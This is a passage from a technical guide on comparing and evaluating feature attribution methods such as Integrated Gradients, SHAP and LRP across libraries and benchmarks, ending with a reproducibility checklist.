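Two sets of attributions for the same data can disagree because the methods differ, because two libraries implement one method differently, or because the models differ. To find out which, the user has to change one of these at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Model, inputs, explained output, baseline, treatment of signs and channels | Rank correlation, top-k overlap |
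| Library | All of these, plus every setting of the method | Largest difference between scores, before and after normalisation |
| Model | Inputs, explained class, method and its settings | Distance after normalisation, or share of the scores in one region |

A different LRP rule counts as a different method here, since switching to z-plus was enough to change a ranking on the toy network.

Comparing two models also requires knowing how much attribution scores vary by chance. If the two models' scores differ no more than those from two training runs of the same network, the difference may be due to randomness in training.

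### Measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two methods rank the features, usually by absolute score. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that the two methods share. To measure the distance between the methods, the user can divide each feature's absolute score by the method's total to get its share of the credit, then add up the absolute differences between the two methods' shares. Half of that sum is the fraction of the credit that would have to move between features to make the shares equal.

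```python
def compare(a, b, k):
    a, b = a.abs().flatten(), b.abs().flatten()
    rank = spearmanr(a, b).statistic            # from scipy.stats
    top_a, top_b = (set(t.topk(k).indices.tolist()) for t in (a, b))
    moved = (a / a.sum() - b / b.sum()).abs().sum() / 2
    return rank, len(top_a & top_b) / k, moved
```

For row 2 of Captum's toy network, the three measures are:

| Pair | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Credit moved |
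|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and feature ablation | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% |

Ablation looks almost identical to Integrated Gradients on the three measures, although its scores account for only three quarters of the change in output. None of the measures depends on the sum of the scores, so the user should compare the sums separately.

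Taking absolute values also hides reversed signs. Zennit's two starting points for relevance gave scores with opposite signs on this row. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signed values.

For images, top-k overlap is often more informative than rank correlation. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, most of them usually close to zero, and the order of those unimportant pixels can dominate the rank correlation. The overlap has to be compared with chance, because two random maps of this size share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

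It is best to compute agreement for each row of the dataset and then look at the distribution. Suppose one method gives two rows the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives them (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both methods have average scores of (0.5, 0.5), but they disagree completely on every row.

### One name, different numbers

Two libraries that implement the same formula should agree up to rounding. If they don't, dividing one set of scores by the other helps locate the cause. A constant ratio within each image means only the scale differs, as with Captum and Zennit, which start LRP from different relevance values. A ratio that varies from pixel to pixel suggests that the libraries use different rules or baselines, or treat some layer differently.

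Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a difference of this second type in Captum's DeepLift and traced it to the way the implementation treats softmax. The original DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits and then normalising the scores by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. Suppose a feature adds 2 to every logit. Its average contribution is also 2, so its normalised score is 0 for every class. This is correct because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

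Captum does the reverse. It normalises when the user explains softmax outputs, and doesn't when the user explains logits. Lee and colleagues tested this on a network in which some features add the same amount to every logit. The error is the mean squared score of those features:

| DeepLIFT setting | Error |
|---|---|
| Captum, softmax outputs | 62.9 ± 80.5 |
| Captum, logits | 0.991 ± 0.016 |
| Logits with normalisation | 0 |

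The first row is a real fault, since the features have no effect on the probabilities. The second row is less clearly a fault, because these features do change each logit, so a correct explanation of one logit should give them credit. The benchmark counts that credit as an error because it tests for effects on the predicted class. On ordinary trained networks for the same data, Captum's DeepLift had an error of only 0.002, so a user might never have noticed the problem.

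SHAP's `TreeExplainer` computes a different quantity depending on whether the user supplies background data, and Captum and Inseq reduce the same embedding scores to token scores in different ways.

### Quantus and metrics on the user's own model

Agreement between methods doesn't show that either is right, so toolkits also score each method separately. Quantus, a Python library, applies its metrics to whatever model and data the user has. Hedström (2024), a tutorial by its lead developer, lists 37 metrics in six groups:

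| Group | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the output change when high-scoring features change? | Pixel-flipping |
| Robustness | Do the scores stay similar when the input changes slightly? | Max-sensitivity |
| Localisation | Do high scores fall inside a region that the user marked? | Pointing game |
| Complexity | Do a few features get most of the score? | Sparseness |
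| Randomisation | Do the scores change when random weights replace the trained ones? | Model parameter randomisation test |
| Axiomatic | Do the scores have a required mathematical property? | Completeness |

No group is enough by itself. A map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly robust and explains nothing.

The function `quantus.evaluate` takes a set of metrics and a set of attribution methods. The user can supply a custom function, stored scores, or the name of a built-in method, which Quantus runs through Captum, tf-explain or Zennit. Stored scores don't work for max-sensitivity and similar metrics, which have to compute new attributions for altered inputs.

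The tutorial's results table gives four Captum methods exactly the same localisation score, 0.595, and the same sparseness, 0.534, although their sparseness ranged from 0.31 to 0.60 earlier in the notebook. The most likely explanation is that one method ran four times under different names.

A later part of the notebook ranks three methods under 24 settings of a faithfulness metric to show that the ranking depends on the settings. But the code never passes the method's name, and its calls for Saliency and GradientShap are identical. Their first scores still differ, at −0.035 and −0.143, presumably because the metric alters randomly chosen pixels. The changes in ranking are therefore poor evidence about the methods, but they show how noisy the metric can be with only ten random subsets per image. Running a metric twice on the same stored attributions reveals this noise.

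### A deletion test with three replacement values

Pixel-flipping is a deletion test. It replaces pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's output after each replacement. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly.

The result depends on the replacement value. Take a model that reads the brightness of three patches, from 0 for black to 1 for white:

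$$f = 4x_1 + 2x_2 - 6x_3$$

The image is (1, 1, 0), so the third patch is black, and the output is 6. Integrated Gradients scores the patches (4, 2, 0) with a black baseline and (2, 1, 3) with a grey baseline of 0.5. Deleting patches from highest to lowest score gives the order 1, 2, 3 for the black baseline and 3, 1, 2 for the grey one. The table shows the output after each deletion, with the mean in brackets (lower is better).

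| Replacement | Scores from black baseline | Scores from grey baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2, 0, 0 (0.67) | 6, 2, 0 (2.67) |
| Grey | 4, 3, 0 (2.33) | 3, 1, 0 (1.33) |
| White | 6, 6, 0 (4) | 0, 0, 0 (0) |

Attributions computed with a black baseline score best when the deletion test replaces patches with black, but not when it uses another replacement. In a linear model, the matching baseline always gives the best deletion order, because deleting a patch lowers the output by exactly the score the patch gets when the replacement value is the baseline. The test mostly measures whether the method and the metric represent a missing patch in the same way. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines how the choice of baseline affects such metrics.

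Quantus replaces pixels with black by default, and offers white, the mean and random values as alternatives. Captum's default baseline is zero, which is grey for many normalised images. A user who keeps both defaults may compute the scores against one reference and test them against another. Pixel-flipping changes one pixel at a time by default, which takes about 50,000 model runs for a 224 by 224 image. Changing 224 pixels per step reduces this to 224 runs.

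Deletion tests can fail even with a sensible replacement value. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that deletion, like occlusion, fails when either of two features is enough for the output, because the one deleted first looks useless. Another kind of test retrains the model without the top features and measures the loss of accuracy. This avoids testing the model on images unlike its training data, but the new model may learn to use another feature that works equally well. Accuracy then barely drops, so an attribution that was correct for the original model scores poorly.

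### Planted artefacts

Zhou and colleagues proposed testing attributions on models that must rely on a known feature. Earlier studies had added a cue to images and assumed that the model would use it. In one such dataset, Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animal alone, so it was unclear which one an attribution should highlight.

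They solved this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the images with a positive label. The alteration was a blur, a change of brightness or hue, pixel noise, or a watermark. A network can only predict these labels well by using the alteration, so nearly all of the attribution should fall in the altered region.

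Of the 100 networks trained this way, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its scores in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. SHAP also found watermarks more easily when they were more visible, but people need the most help with artefacts they can't easily see. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a dry run before any real analysis by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that their attribution method finds it.

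### OpenXAI and XAI-Units

OpenXAI supplies datasets, trained models and metrics, so different researchers can test their methods under the same conditions. Most of the datasets are real, so the correct attributions are unknown. OpenXAI can also generate clustered synthetic data, for which the correct attributions follow from the data if the model is as accurate as possible. Lee and colleagues object that a trained model is rarely that accurate and may use the features differently.

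XAI-Units avoids this problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Each small network has one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between two features, and comes with matching synthetic data. For most of the tabular tests, Lee and colleagues define the right scores by setting features to zero and recording the change in output. The package runs Captum's methods. It also covers images and text, using trained models and a mask of the relevant region.

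The table shows the mean squared error for the handcrafted networks, averaged over five trials:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interactions | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.094 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 |
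| Shapley sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 |
| LIME, linear | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table handles a weighted sum. In the other columns, a nonzero error can come from how the benchmark defines the right answer. In the conflict test, the second feature cancels the first's effect. If the first would add 1 to the output, the benchmark's answer is (1, −1). The gradient methods give (0, 0), which hides the conflict. The exact Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5), because the cancelling feature has an effect only in the orders where it comes second. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the values follow from Shapley's formula.

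The interaction test has the same problem. When a categorical feature doubles or triples the weight of a numeric one, the benchmark attributes their joint effect entirely to the numeric feature, while Shapley values divide it between the two.

The column for meaningful zeros is even harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues designed this test for features for which zero carries information, such as heart rate, and say that such a zero should ideally get a nonzero score. But their formula calculates the correct score by replacing the feature with zero, which changes nothing if it is already zero. So a perfect result in this column doesn't show that a method gives meaningful zeros a nonzero score.

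KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the difference between their results needs another explanation. The more likely cause is that KernelSHAP used too few samples. By default, Captum's KernelSHAP runs the model on only 25 altered inputs, while Shapley sampling uses 25 complete feature orders, or about 500 altered inputs for 20 features. Lee and colleagues instead attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its linear surrogate model, which fits nonlinear networks badly, but with enough samples its regression returns the Shapley values for any model. Running KernelSHAP with more samples would show whether the errors come from the method or from Captum's default.

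For the text test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". On the version that did this most reliably, feature ablation scored a perfect 1.00 for identifying the word, followed by Shapley sampling at 0.67, LIME at 0.37, KernelSHAP at 0.14 and Integrated Gradients at 0.04. On the less heavily trained version, the order was the same but no method scored above 0.08. Ablation has an advantage in this test because a single word triggers the response.

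The image test compares two models. For a convolutional network trained with balanced backgrounds, all three methods tested put about 95% of their scores on the object. For a network trained on images where certain backgrounds went with certain objects, this share was about 50%. The attributions seem to follow what each network learned, although the two networks were also tested on different images.

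### Watermarks and image brightness

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, reach a much more negative conclusion, using the same test images for every network. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings:

- confounded, with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each
- no watermark at all.

For each setting, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data. Accuracy, measured as the area under the curve in percent, confirms that the confounded networks used the watermark:

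| Training setting | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

They then computed attributions for every test image with and without the watermark. Their main measure is the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermark's area divided by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, it was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it. Since the watermark covers 12% of the pixels, a value of 2 means its area gets about 24% of the total absolute score.

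The next table shows the percentage of the variation in this measure that each factor explains. Deconvolution is a gradient method that passes only positive values back through each ReLU.

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP, epsilon | LRP, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test image | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Confounded or balanced training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

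An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced maps similar to the attribution maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the image (its salience). A user who sees a highlighted watermark therefore can't tell whether the network relies on it to predict the class.

In a second experiment, they changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. All methods except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness channel in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not brightness predicted the class in training.

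The networks trained without watermarks had the highest watermark scores. Their accuracy fell from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded test images, so they did respond to the watermark, and the high scores may correctly describe what changed the output. Clark and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a feature should score highly only if it is associated with the class. The small difference in scores between the confounded and balanced networks is stronger evidence of failed attribution than these high scores, because only the confounded networks gained accuracy from the watermark.

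Taking absolute values may also have hidden part of that difference. If the watermark covers four pixels, scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) give the same result on the study's measure, but the first set sums to 4, a strong net contribution towards one class, and the second sums to 0. Summing the signed scores inside the watermark would show whether the methods can separate the two kinds of network.

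### What the defaults contributed

Clark and colleagues used Captum 0.7.0 with its default settings for every method except alpha-beta LRP, which they computed with Zennit. They deliberately didn't tune any parameters, and they tested only one type of convolutional network.

The default baseline of zero probably explains part of the result. In their images, 0 is black and 1 is the brightest value, and the watermark is light. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, so bright pixels get larger scores. If a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9, a background pixel has a value of 0.3 and their average gradients are equal, the watermark pixel's score is three times as large.

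The researchers also trained networks on images with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white. The images contained the same information, and accuracy hardly changed. But the two pixels in the example now have values of 0.1 and 0.7, a ratio of 1 to 7. In the study, the watermark now lowered the relative scores for Gradient SHAP and epsilon LRP in all three settings, and for Integrated Gradients in two.

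Captum's default baseline is zero, so inverting the pixel values also changes the baseline from a black image to a white one. If the baseline had stayed black, two networks that compute the same function of the picture would have had identical Integrated Gradients scores. The reversal is therefore evidence against a baseline of zero more than against Integrated Gradients. The brightness experiment also fits this explanation, because Deconvolution, the only exception, doesn't multiply by the input.

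Deconvolution and alpha-beta LRP still highlighted the watermark after the inversion, so the baseline can't explain everything, and other kinds of salience must matter too. The study is worth repeating with several baselines, and with LRP composites that use different rules for different layers.

Many people use the defaults, so the study is a fair warning about common practice. It is weaker evidence about how well the methods can work with carefully chosen settings.

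The alpha-beta parameters for repeating the study with Zennit should be 2 and 1, not the 2 and −1 given in the paper.

### Testing the metrics

The metrics that rank attribution methods also need testing. Clark and colleagues object that faithfulness metrics favor attributions to suppressors, which are features that are unrelated to the class but help the model remove noise from another feature. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal of 1 plus noise of 3, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and the model computes $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the output to 4, so a deletion test rates $x_2$ as important. That rating is right for finding the features the model uses but wrong for finding features that predict the class, so two metrics can disagree because they measure different things.

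One response is to evaluate the metrics themselves. MetaQuantus, the companion library to *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), does this by adding noise to the input or the network's weights. Slight noise should hardly affect a metric's scores or its ranking of methods, while strong noise should change them. In Hedström's tutorial, the noise on the weights has a standard deviation of 0.001 for the slight case and 0.5 for the strong one. This can expose an erratic metric, but a stable metric may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a deletion test that replaces pixels with black could pass and would still favour methods that use a black baseline.

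A faithfulness score of 0.18 means little without a reference value. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes comparing an attribution with its inverse, and Quantus implements this comparison for many of its metrics. Quantus also provides constant maps, random maps and an edge filter as controls. If the edge filter scores as well as the attribution method, the method's score is not evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

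Researchers can also test attributions on constructed models, which is the best way to find programming errors, as the DeepLIFT case shows. These tests can't establish which method is best, because the right answer depends on how the benchmark divides joint effects. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones.

For most users, a test tied to their own task is more useful than a general ranking. Someone looking for watermarks can plant one and train two networks, one that relies on it and one that gains nothing from it, then check whether the attributions distinguish the two networks on the same images. The second network is essential because a method that highlights every watermark would otherwise pass. The CIFAR-10 check of SpRAy also used clean networks for comparison.

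### Checklist for a reproducible comparison

1. **Versions.** Record the exact versions of the attribution library, the evaluation toolkit and the framework.
2. **Models.** Save the weights and the training seed, and confirm that the model was in evaluation mode. To compare two ways of training, train several networks for each.
3. **Inputs.** List the row numbers and the preprocessing, including which value stands for black.
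4. **Targets.** State the class, whether it is the true or the predicted one, and whether the scores explain a logit, a probability or a log-probability.
5. **Baselines.** Save the actual baseline or background rows and the model's output on them. Repeat the comparison with at least one other baseline.
6. **Rules and settings.** Write out every value, including the defaults. For LRP, give the rule for each layer as a formula, the canonizers and the starting relevance.
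7. **Seeds and samples.** Give the number of steps, subsets or orders, and repeat any random method with a second seed.
8. **Aggregation.** Say how the scores were combined over channels, tokens and rows, and whether this happened before or after dropping the signs.
9. **Metrics.** Report the replacement value, the number of features per step and the results for at least two replacement values. Include a random map and an edge filter where they apply.
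10. **Raw scores.** Publish the unprocessed scores for a few rows, so that others can check their own installation before repeating the whole study.
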